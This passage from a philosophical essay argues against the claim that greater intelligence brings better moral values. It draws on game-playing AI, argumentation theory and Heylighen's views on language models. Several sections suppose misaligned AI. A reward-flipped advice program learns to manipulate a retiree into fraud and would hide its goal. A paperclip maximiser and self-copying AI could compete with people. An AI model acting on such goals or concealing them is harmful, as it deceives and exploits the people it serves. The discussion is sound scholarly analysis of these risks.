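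Breadth and depth compete for the same budget. Kanwal and colleagues use a simplified formula for the cost of considering breadth *b* to depth *H*:

Cost = αb + βbHᵖ

The constants α, β and *p* depend on how much effort each kind of work takes. If all three equal 1, the total effort is b(1 + H). The full network has five people and six links, so its breadth is 11, and a budget of 55 allows a depth of four. Suppose the platform treats the two extremists as one group and the two moderates as another, but keeps the connector separate. It then has three units and two links, so its breadth is 5 and the same budget allows a depth of ten. At depth four it would still wrongly sanction the connector, but at depth ten it gets the right answer. Grouping introduces no error here because the members of each pair are exactly alike.

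Kanwal and colleagues define moral progress as a reduction in expected regret on the same budget. This measures progress towards a fixed moral objective, and they say explicitly that they don't mean "convergence on a uniquely correct morality". The mathematics would also work with a different objective. If the platform's only objective were advertising revenue, using its budget better would increase revenue, and that would count as progress by the same measure. They also suggest building AI systems whose moral reasoning expands with their computing capacity, rather than systems that copy human judgments. But extra capacity would make such a system morally better only if it already had a good objective.

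They also interpret ethical theories as strategies for using limited resources. In their deliberately simplified scheme, utilitarians consider many people and add up their welfare. Contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person affected, consider fewer people in more depth and focus on whoever fares worst. Virtue ethicists rely on dispositions they learned in advance, so they don't need to look ahead at all. Different uses of limited resources may explain some moral disagreements between people who share the same values, since one person may consider more people and another may consider more distant consequences.

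Other disagreements would remain even with unlimited computation. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 1 units of welfare, and another gives them 5 each. A utilitarian prefers the first, because the total is 11 rather than 10. A contractualist of the kind in the model prefers the second, because the worse-off person gets 5 rather than 1. Both have considered everyone affected and calculated correctly, so more computation wouldn't change either answer.

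## Does a more intelligent reasoner need better value judgments?

According to steps 4 and 5 of the convergence argument, a more intelligent reasoner takes on harder problems, where more depends on how it chooses what to examine, so it needs better values. If "values" means only search-guiding values, like the burglar's preference for dark windows, we can test both steps without settling any moral question.

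### What a cut saves and what it risks

A reasoner might keep only the three most promising of 30 options at each step, like the chess program that looked twelve moves ahead. Over eight steps, this cuts the number of possible paths from about 6.6 × 10¹¹ (30⁸) to 6,561 (3⁸).

She would save just as much time by choosing the three options at random, but the right option would then survive each cut only one time in ten, and all eight cuts only once in 100 million attempts. Good judgment makes the right answer more likely to remain at the end, without making the search any shorter.

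Let *p* be the probability that the right option survives one cut. If the cuts are independent, the probability that it survives *n* of them is pⁿ. With *p* = 0.9, the right option survives eight cuts 43% of the time and forty cuts only 1.5% of the time. To keep it 90% of the time, the reasoner needs a *p* of about 0.987 for eight cuts and 0.997 for forty. That means she can throw out the right option no more than about once in 76 cuts on the shorter problem and once in 380 on the longer one.

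A reasoner could make up for poor judgment by keeping more options at each step. If she keeps five instead of three, she has about 60 times as many paths to examine over eight steps, which may be manageable, but about 750 million times as many over forty steps.

These figures are too pessimistic in some cases. If several paths lead to a good enough answer, only one has to survive. With *p* = 0.9 and five such paths that survive or fail independently, at least one gets through eight cuts 94% of the time. Over forty cuts, she would need about 155 paths to reach 90%. Mistakes may also come from a single blind spot. Someone whose blind spot affects one problem in ten, and who makes no other mistakes, will succeed on the other nine however long those problems are.

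So longer problems do need better judgment, as step 4 requires, but that need depends on the problem, not on the intelligence of whoever is working on it. If two accountants face the same decision, the more intelligent one may manage with worse judgment, because she can examine arguments the other would have to drop.

### How game programs combine judgment with search

Researchers can measure judgment and search separately in board games. In Go, two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil.

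AlphaGo's judgment comes from neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on a few moves. Its value network is an evaluation function, which estimates how promising a position is without searching to the end of the game.

The policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. A second version then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned to predict who would win when this second version played both sides. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as using the second version to play out many games from a position, and they took 15,000 times less computation.

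When AlphaGo has to move, it repeats the following steps many times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves with the highest estimated value plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it.
2. When it reaches a new position, the policy network gives probabilities for the next moves.
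3. It estimates who will win from there by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game, played to the end.
4. It uses this estimate to update the value of every move on the path.

The program then plays the move it has tried most often. The bonus keeps it from dismissing a move too soon. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.40 and the search has tried it 19 times, while another has a probability of 0.04 and the search hasn't tried it. The first move's bonus is proportional to 0.40/(19 + 1), or 0.02, and the second's to 0.04/(0 + 1), or 0.04. If the two moves have similar estimated values, the search will try the second one next. Unlike a reasoner that discards unpromising options for good, the search gives them less attention but can still return to them.

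Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaGo played better when the weaker of two policy networks guided its search. The stronger network was self-taught and won more than 80% of its games against the weaker one, which had learned from people. They suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-taught network concentrates on the single best one. Even in Go, choosing the best move and choosing which moves to consider appear to be different skills.

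A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the two networks with one that does both jobs. A search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose without it, so they trained the network to match the results of its own searches and to predict the winner. The improved network then guided better searches, which provided better training.

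On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points gives a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero's finished network scored 3,055 without search, close to the 3,144 of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui with search. With search, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. Its network's judgment was good enough to replace nearly all of the older program's searching, yet search still raised its rating by 2,130 points.

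Step 5 can be read as a prediction that more capable reasoners will have better search-guiding values. AlphaGo Zero is perhaps the best evidence for that prediction, because its powerful search produced better judgment. But its training depended on the rules of Go, which determine who has won each game. As Dennett complained, life provides no such result, so the accountant can't train her judgment by making the same decision a million times and counting the wins.

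In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version of the method, AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. The difference in computation was smaller than the difference in positions examined, because a neural network needs far more computation to assess a position than a conventional program does. Training AlphaZero's judgment also took a lot of computation, with 5,000 specialised chips used to generate the training games.

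### How much search is good judgment worth?

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search during a game can be replaced by additional training. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of pieces. On a 9 × 9 board, a player trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position.

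More search can also make up for less training. A player that searches 15 times as much as its opponent can match it with a tenth of the training. On a fixed problem, the more powerful reasoner can therefore get the same result with worse judgment, which is the reverse of step 5. Jones hadn't expected training to substitute so well for search, because searching during a game had seemed to take much less compute. His explanation was that a search has to improve only one decision, whereas training has to improve decisions in every position that might come up.

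His results also support step 4, because harder problems required more training. With the amount of search held fixed, adding one row and one column to the board raised the training needed for perfect play about sevenfold. At that rate, perfect play on a 9 × 9 board takes about 118,000 times as much training as on a 3 × 3 board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), by other researchers, reports that playing strength also grows with the logarithm of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

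Jones noticed that a player with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. The same would happen if both players drew random numbers, the stronger player drew twice as many, and the highest number won. He thought the match between the two results might be a coincidence. In the random-number game, everyone can see which number is highest, but a reasoner who generates many possible answers may be unable to tell which is best.

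The difference matters for language models, which can attempt the same question many times. If a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A small model that is right 10% of the time will produce at least one right answer in ten attempts 65% of the time. Running a model ten times as large once takes about as much computation as those ten attempts, so the small model is the better choice if the large one is right only 50% of the time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted this trade-off to 106 models and eight kinds of simple task. They found that developers who plan to sample a model repeatedly should train a much smaller one on much more text than they would under the usual guidelines. All the models they tested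 had fewer than a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

But Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the answers was right. Someone who has to submit one answer and can't tell which of the ten are right will still be right only 10% of the time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that the gains from longer deliberation depend on the task and on how the system checks its answers.

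A poor method of checking can even make extra search harmful. Suppose a crowd guesses the weight of a 500 kg ox, and a typical guess is wrong by 10 kg. A judge picks the guess nearest to her own estimate. If her estimate is 501 kg, a larger crowd helps, because she is more likely to find a guess close to 501. If her estimate is 540 kg, a larger crowd makes her more likely to find a guess close to 540, and she would do better to pick a guess at random.

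Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a mathematical model of this kind. When the judge's standard is nearly right, the expected error keeps falling as the number of candidate answers grows, but when the standard is badly wrong, adding candidates beyond a certain point can increase the error. They found a similar limit when small language models answered school mathematics problems and a second model scored the answers. In their mathematical model, the advantage of extra search also shrank as the task became harder.

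This partly restores the force of step 5. More search can replace good judgment about where to look only if the reasoner can recognise a good answer when she finds one. If she can't, greater power may lead her more reliably to the wrong answer.

### Ranking the values behind arguments

The accountant can decide which of her values matter most, even though she can't find out who has won. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, the computer scientist Bench-Capon allowed for such decisions by labelling each argument in Dung's diagrams with the value it serves and ranking the values. An attack fails if the attacked argument serves a higher-ranked value than its attacker. Otherwise it succeeds, including when both arguments serve the same value.

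His main example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. Bench-Capon considers six arguments, each of which promotes either life or property. The table shows which arguments survive under each ranking of the two values.

| Argument | Value | Attackers | Life first | Property first |
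|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need: a person may use others' property to save his own life | Life | Pay, Danger | Fails | Fails |
| Pay: Hal may take the insulin only if he makes good the loss | Property | Poverty | Survives | Survives |
| Poverty: nobody should die because he is too poor to pay | Life | Theft, Limit | Fails | Fails |
| Theft: even starvation is no defence to theft | Property | Need | Survives | Survives |
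| Danger: Carla may die without her insulin | Life | Pay | Survives | Fails |
| Limit: nobody may save himself by endangering someone else | Life | Need | Survives | Survives |

If life ranks first, Pay's attack on Danger fails, so Danger survives. Danger then defeats Need, which serves the same value. Only Need attacked Theft and Limit, so both survive, and Limit defeats Poverty. Poverty was Pay's only attacker, so Pay survives too.

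If property ranks first, Poverty's attack on Pay fails. Pay survives and defeats both Need and Danger. Theft and Limit then have no attackers left, and they defeat Poverty. Under both rankings Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. People who disagree about whether life or property matters more can therefore agree about what Hal should do.

Bench-Capon then changes the case so that Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, which removes Danger. The outcome now depends on how the values are ranked. If life ranks first, Need and Poverty survive, and Hal may take the insulin without paying. If property ranks first, Pay, Theft and Limit survive, and he may not.

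The two versions also show how a reasoner can reach a better conclusion without better values. Suppose Carla is diabetic, but someone who ranks life first hasn't thought about what she will do without her insulin. He will conclude that Hal owes her nothing. Once he thinks of Danger, he will change his mind, although he still ranks life and property as he did before. He needed another argument, and we would expect an intelligent person to be good at finding arguments.

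A complete ranking of the values gives exactly one outcome if no loop of attacks is made up entirely of arguments that serve the same value. The accountant's arguments for reporting her colleague and for warning him privately attack each other. If one serves the firm's property and the other serves the keeping of promises, ranking either value above the other settles the dispute. If she sees both as protecting the firm's property, no ranking can settle it, because both attacks succeed.

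When the condition holds, she can also compute the outcome quickly. She accepts every argument that no other argument defeats, rejects every argument that the accepted ones defeat, removes both groups, and repeats the process with what is left. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) note in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* that this takes polynomial time, so a ranking makes tractable a problem that is NP-complete in Dung's model.

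The problem becomes hard again if she wants to know how much depends on her ranking. Deciding whether an argument is acceptable under at least one ranking is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is acceptable under every ranking is co-NP-complete, which is hard in a similar way. Ten values have 3,628,800 possible rankings. Kim and colleagues identified some kinds of dispute in which both questions are easy to answer, but there is no known fast method for the general case. Applying a set of priorities is therefore much easier than finding out which conclusions would still hold if the priorities changed.

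Any complete ranking, good or bad, makes the calculation this easy. An accountant who put her own convenience above honesty, promises and the welfare of children would decide as quickly as a conscientious one. In *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, Bench-Capon discusses the fable in which an ant works all summer while a grasshopper plays, and the grasshopper then begs for food in winter. If the ant ranks justice above the grasshopper's life, it may refuse to share its food, and the grasshopper dies. If it ranks mercy above justice, it shares. Both rankings settle the ant's decision. The number of arguments is therefore a reason to have some ranking of values, but not a reason to have a good one.

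### No heuristic suits every problem

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no reasoner, however intelligent, can find search-guiding values that work across all possible problems if every problem is given equal weight. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that all algorithms then perform equally well on average.

The weather forecasters were in the same position when every sequence of sunny and rainy days was equally likely. Likewise, if every arrangement of full and empty boxes is equally likely, someone who finds a coin in one box is no more likely to find another in the box next to it than in any other closed box.

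But real problems have patterns. If people usually put coins in neighbouring boxes, a searcher who has found one coin can find others faster by checking the boxes beside it. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that when the options vary continuously, as temperatures do, the equality holds only under a few probability models of little practical importance. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions under which such theorems hold when some problems are likelier than others, and concludes that we shouldn't expect those conditions to be met. Wolpert also describes "free lunch" theorems, which identify advantages that one algorithm has over another before we know anything about the problem.

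Even with these qualifications, values that guide search are better or worse for a particular domain and goal. A program trying to lose at chess would need very different evaluations from AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's designers used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

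So step 5 is most plausible as a claim about learning. A more intelligent reasoner may be better at learning values that guide its search well in whatever domain it enters, as AlphaZero learned them in three games. But each game had rules that determined the result, and AlphaZero got better only at scoring well under those rules.

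## Are the values that guide a search moral values?

According to step 6 of the convergence argument, good search-guiding values are moral values, or bring moral values with them. AlphaZero's judgment of chess positions doesn't support step 6, but chess is a closed game in which nobody gets hurt. Heylighen comes close to supporting it. He argues that in the open world an intelligence can't work unless its values and knowledge develop together, and that language models, which learn from human writing, have absorbed human ethics along with human knowledge.

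### How living things came to have values

A ball rolls wherever someone kicks it and doesn't come back, but a thirsty animal will walk for miles to find water. Heylighen attributes the difference to natural selection, since organisms that did nothing to keep themselves alive left no descendants. He borrows the term "vicarious selector" from Donald Campbell, who founded the evolutionary study of knowledge, for a mechanism inside an organism that rejects a bad action before the action can kill it. For example, an animal that bites into a poisonous berry spits it out because it tastes bitter. Without a sense of taste, the animal would swallow the poison and be eliminated by natural selection.

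Even a single cell has such a mechanism, because its membrane lets food in and keeps toxins out. More recent selectors let us act further in advance. Pain makes us pull back from a thorn, but if we can see the bush and imagine the pain, we can walk round it. Any selector makes mistakes, as when a sweet fruit turns out to be poisonous. Animals that keep making the same mistake die out, so over many generations evolution adds corrections.

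Heylighen stresses that these mechanisms never combine their outputs into a single score. A very hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers that she wants to lose weight once she is less hungry. The crack of a twig can switch behavior from approach to escape. He thinks this inconsistency makes people adaptable, and that competing concerns usually restrain extreme plans.

But nothing in this account makes the values moral. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he blames it for pecking orders, wars and the poisoning of rivals. A courtier who senses at once which rival to fear and which guard will take a bribe has excellent vicarious selectors. He may also have competing concerns, such as greed, fear and vanity, that keep him from acting rashly.

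### The frame problem and relevance

The frame problem began in 1969 as a puzzle about logic. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted programs to reason about the effects of actions, and found that they themselves also had to state what each action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later broadened the puzzle into a problem about relevance.

Dennett illustrated the broad version in 1984 with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The second is still working through the side effects of its plan, such as whether moving the wagon would change the colour of the walls, when the bomb explodes. The third knows that it should ignore irrelevant effects, but its bomb explodes while it is going through thousands of them one by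 one to ignore them.

The third robot fails because checking and rejecting a possibility also takes time. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke makes this point in his lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis* and argues that people somehow go straight to a small part of the possibilities, an ability he calls relevance realization.

One of his examples is a puzzle that Herbert Simon and a colleague used in a 1990 experiment. A chessboard has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes will cover it if each covers two squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Most people start by imagining different arrangements. One participant with mathematical training worked on the puzzle for at least 16 hours, filled 81 pages and didn't solve it. The task is impossible because every domino covers one black square and one white one, while opposite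 corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the other. The colours were visible all along, but people who were thinking about arrangements didn't treat them as relevant.

Heylighen uses the frame problem to argue that intelligence can't be separate from values. If an agent first built a neutral model of the world, then listed everything it could do, and only then consulted its values, it would be as stuck as the second robot. It needs values that affect what it notices. He says human sight already works this way, because it picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background.

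This is a good argument that any intelligence needs values to guide its search, but it doesn't follow that those values have to be moral, and research on relevance gives a reason to doubt it. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argue that relevance realization is becoming the criterion for what counts as cognitive. A later paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, attributes this ability to all organisms, "from bacteria to humans". A bacterium that swims towards sugar has realized what is relevant to it, but it isn't a moral agent.

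### Where virtue enters Vervaeke's account

In *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, Vervaeke and Ferraro (2013) connect relevance with a good life. They hold that information is important to a person if it helps her satisfy her goals. They also think nobody could write a theory of which things are relevant, just as nobody could list the features that make every creature fit. Fitness depends on the environment, so thick fur that helps an animal in the Arctic can kill it in the desert. But they think science can describe the process by which people find things relevant.

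In their account, this process is the basis of intelligence. Rationality is using intelligence to improve how one uses intelligence, for example by looking for one's own biases. Wisdom is using rationality to improve one's rationality, and it aims at a good life. They call expertise "largely value neutral", since an expert can use her skill for good or evil, but they call wisdom "inherently virtuous".

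Vervaeke and Ferraro don't think greater intelligence reliably leads to wisdom. If it did, that would support step 6. They cite the psychologist Keith Stanovich's evidence that intelligence mostly doesn't predict whether people behave rationally. They also argue that the same flexible, self-reinforcing processes that make people intelligent can trap them in foolishness. For example, a depressed man may blame himself for every setback, which deepens his depression and makes the next setback look like his fault too.

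Their account includes virtue because they think a good life has to be satisfying, meaningful and morally respectable. To be morally respectable, a person's life has to seem so both to him and to those whose moral judgment he respects. A slaveholder who respected only the moral judgment of other slaveholders could meet this condition. So even the wisdom they describe would need a further standard to rule out serious wrongs.

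### What language models absorb

Heylighen thinks language models avoid the frame problem by going straight to a few plausible next words, rather than listing every possible answer and scoring each one. They give extra weight to the parts of the conversation that matter most for predicting what comes next. Which words are plausible depends on the values of the people whose writing the models learned from. After "Killing innocent people is", a model is very likely to continue with something like "evil", and practically certain not to continue with "a type of motor sport".

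He applies this to Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into them. Heylighen thinks a language model asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production will never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training, except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom, makes that a plausible step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and goals as independent, doesn't apply to language models.

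Heylighen is surely right that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge. But his claim that the texts they learn from are very unlikely to include criminal plans is hard to believe, because crime novels, trial reports and history books are full of them. When the poisoner in a thriller explains her method, the most plausible continuation may be a method that works. Heylighen himself says that developers have to train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions and blackmail notes. That training would be unnecessary if the ability to give relevant answers always kept models from giving harmful ones, but a relevant answer to a request for a blackmail note is a note that frightens its victim.

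He also distinguishes the acquired preferences of language models from the inherent values of organisms. A model doesn't have to keep itself alive, so he thinks it has no drive to dominate anyone, and it takes its goals from its users. That is somewhat reassuring if the users are decent, but an agent that takes its goals from other people can also take bad ones, so the distinction does little to help a defender of step 6.

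### Does inquiry rest on value judgments?

Some philosophers have argued that even science depends on values. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He pointed out that they are imprecise and often conflict. Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred theory until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's theory was more consistent with the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps, which assumed a stationary earth. Copernicus's theory was simpler in one sense, because it needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of its motion, where Ptolemy's needed two. But astronomers had to do about as much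 calculation with either theory.

Kuhn called criteria such as accuracy and simplicity "values" because they influence scientists' choices without determining them. Two scientists who care about both can reasonably prefer different theories.

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued more generally that we can't establish facts without judging which explanations are coherent, plausible or simple, and that these are value judgments. He also argued that some words both describe and evaluate. If we call a teacher cruel, we describe how he treats his pupils and criticise him for it. Putnam doubted that anyone could separate the description from the criticism, because someone who couldn't imagine seeing things as the critic does wouldn't know which new cases to call cruel.

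Putnam didn't claim that simplicity is a moral value, so a defender of step 6 can't get that conclusion from him. Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, thinks even the word "value" is a mistake here. He agrees that scientists use criteria such as simplicity, but says they use them to get closer to the truth, whereas we usually think of values as things we prize for their own sake. He adds that people can choose their values but not which criteria work. For example, reading entrails won't predict the future, however highly a community prizes it.

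Moral realists would reject Norton's second point, because they think people can be mistaken about moral values too. But his first point alone casts doubt on step 6, because if simplicity is a means of finding the truth, it can help a poisoner understand a drug as well as it helps a doctor.

Moral values seem to matter when an inquirer decides how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to consider how serious a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal contaminant than that a harmless drug has the right colour. Norton replies that scientists make such judgments as members of society, not as scientists.

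Whichever of them is right, the moral judgment affects how much evidence the accountant needs. Suppose she had only suspected her colleague, and thought a false accusation nine times as bad as letting a real fraud continue. If *p* is the probability that he is guilty, the expected harm of reporting him is 9(1 − *p*), and the expected harm of keeping quiet is *p*. She should report him only if *p* is greater than 0.9. If she cared nothing about accusing an innocent man, she might report him on a rumour. Her inquiry would end sooner and still serve her purposes.

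### One learning procedure, two goals

The main objection to step 6 is that it equivocates by changing the meaning of "value". Steps 3 to 5 use the word in the wider sense, which includes search-guiding values, but step 6 uses it in the moral sense. If the argument keeps to the wider sense, it shows at most that intelligent reasoners need values that help them search. Using the moral sense throughout would make step 3 false, because AlphaZero selects what to examine without any moral values.

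A simple example shows how little the learning of search-guiding values depends on the goal. Two programs give financial advice by phone to a retired man called Walter. The first gets one point for every $1,000 he gains and loses one for every $1,000 he loses. The second is identical, except that someone has put a minus sign in front of its reward. Both learn by estimating how much each situation is worth, using an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

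V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of situation *s*, R(s, a) is the immediate reward the program can expect from action *a*, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′*. Σ means adding up the values of the possible next situations, each multiplied by its probability. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A situation is therefore worth as much as the best action available in it, counting what is likely to follow.

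Each program can recommend an ordinary savings account, which gains Walter $2,000, and end the call. Or it can ask what worries him. He will say that he is afraid of outliving his money and that he trusts people who take their time. The program can then recommend a pension, which gains him $10,000, or patiently talk him into a fraudulent scheme. There is an 80% chance that he will fall for the scheme and lose $10,000, and a 20% chance that he will back out and lose nothing, so his expected loss is $8,000. With γ = 0.9, the options have these values:

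| Option | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the savings account at once | 2 | −2 |
| Ask what worries him | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| After asking, recommend the pension | 10 | −10 |
| After asking, recommend the fraud | −8 | 8 |

Both programs can learn these numbers through practice. Each can start with an estimate of zero for every option, try the options on many clients like Walter, and after each call move its estimates towards what the equation gives. The first program eventually learns to recommend the pension, and the second learns to recommend the fraud.

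The minus sign reverses the ranking of the last two options but doesn't change the first decision. Both programs ask Walter what worries him, because so much depends on what they do with the answer. They treat the same information as relevant, but then choose opposite actions. If the values that guide a search well were moral values, it would be hard to explain how the second program could have them.

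### Could a single-minded maximiser find good shortcuts?

Walter's case has only a few options, but Heylighen is writing about much larger problems. He thinks a machine that judged everything by one measure, such as the number of paperclips, would face the frame problem again. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and so on without end. It would also have to consider how its solutions interact, since replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would make rust a bigger problem. He calls the idea that such a machine could carry out its plans "astronomically implausible".

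But anyone who builds a school also has to deal with termites and rust. Builders rely on experience of what usually goes wrong rather than listing every possible obstacle, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could do the same. AlphaZero couldn't examine every line of play either, but it learned excellent shortcuts with the result of the game as its only reward. Heylighen has a good argument against a maximiser that tries to calculate everything, but no capable agent, good or bad, works that way.

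His account of evolution also counts against him here. Natural selection favours only fitness, and on his view it produced the whole hierarchy of vicarious selectors. If a single criterion could do that, a single reward might produce a rich set of shortcuts in a machine.

Heylighen could answer that a machine with such a rich set of shortcuts would no longer be single-minded. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, for example, yet many use contraception. A machine trained only to make paperclips might similarly come to care about tidy warehouses or reliable suppliers for their own sake. That is possible, and such a machine would be very different from the one Bostrom imagined. But its new values would come from whatever had helped it make paperclips, so they would include kindness only if kindness had helped it do that.

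Shortcuts are also harder to learn for something like taking over a country, which nobody can practise very often. Heylighen argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in such cases, because societies and markets are too uncertain to predict well. This is a reasonable argument against any machine becoming all-powerful, but the same uncertainty also hinders people who want to end poverty. Some harmful goals also allow plenty of practice, such as swindling, where the swindler finds out every day which stories work.

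Heylighen accepts something close to this at the end of his paper, where he warns that AI systems able to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours, for example by competing with people for electricity. Their intelligence, he says, would make them more dangerous than a computer virus. If he is right, the number of possibilities wouldn't prevent intelligence from serving harmful ends where selection favoured those ends.

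### Understanding what people care about

A defender of step 6 can still reply that most important problems involve other people, and that nobody can solve them without knowing what people care about. Heylighen retells an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine meant to make people happy measures happiness by counting smiles, so it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Several critics have pointed out that this hardly looks like intelligence. A competent agent would know that people want much more than to smile. It couldn't learn this from a list, because most of our values are implicit. When King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, for example, he didn't think to exclude his food.

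This is the best reply to the objection, and it shows that an agent who deals with people needs to understand their values well. But an agent can understand a value without holding it. The second program recognizes Walter's fear of running out of money and uses it to rob him. Heylighen says our ability to read other minds evolved because it made it easier "to cooperate or compete".

Putnam's point about cruelty doesn't show that reasoning well requires good moral values either. Perhaps nobody can use the word "cruel" well without imaginatively grasping what is bad about cruelty. But a cruel teacher can grasp this very well. He chooses a remark because he knows it will humiliate a particular pupil.

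The defender might say that understanding without caring must be shallow. Vervaeke and Ferraro's discussion of marriage advice gives this some support. They think an outsider needs only a good theory of marriage to give a couple useful advice. A husband who wants to save his own marriage needs something more, because he may already know all the facts but not have let them matter to him. When he begins to care, he sees what the facts he already knew mean for how he should live.

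Caring can also affect what a person bothers to find out. A swindler wants to know whether Walter reads his bank statements, but unlike someone who wants to help him, she has no reason to wonder how he will pay for his heating next winter. So an agent with decent goals may well understand more about Walter than a swindler.

But the difference comes from how much of Walter's life each goal involves, and some bad goals involve all of it. A man who wanted revenge on Walter would have as much reason as a close friend to learn what Walter loves, what he is ashamed of and what would still hurt him in ten years.

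We could test the defender's claim by training two programs until they predicted equally well what people would welcome or resent, then rewarding one for helping people and the other for harming them. If understanding a value required holding it, the harmful program should become worse at these predictions. The Bellman equation gives us no reason to expect this, since accurate predictions help both programs earn more reward.

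The harmful program would have to hide its goal, because Walter would stop answering its questions if he knew what it was doing with the answers. This would be its one practical disadvantage, and it would exist only because people defend themselves against those who want to harm them.

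## Would a sufficiently intelligent mind discover what is right and act on it?

Someone could give up the argument about search-guiding values and still expect intelligence to converge with morality. If it is a fact that stealing is wrong, just as it is a fact that 91 isn't prime, then a more intelligent mind should be better at discovering it. They might also argue that a mind that knows stealing is wrong won't steal.

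This route to convergence has three premises, and anyone who expects it to turn out well for humanity needs a fourth:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them.
3. A mind that discovers them will act on them.
4. Acting on them is good for human beings.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the first three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each of them, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a 24% chance.

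The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is almost certainly not human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the other hundred billion galaxies. But we could arrange this only if the third premise were false, because otherwise the machine would follow the true morality whatever its designers wanted.

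### Can reason alone move anyone to act?

Hume and Kant disagreed about the third premise. Hume thought that reason tells us what is true and how to get what we want, but that only a desire can give us a goal. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On his view, the accountant may learn how much her colleague has taken and from whom, but she will act on this only if she already cares about those people, or about honesty.

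Kant thought that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so anyone who can reason has a motive to obey them, whatever else she wants. He imagined a prince who threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could. Kant concluded that recognising a duty can move us even against our love of life. A follower of Hume would say that a man who refuses must care more about honesty than about living. The dispute is hard to settle by watching what people do, because Hume's followers can always explain an action by attributing another desire to the person.

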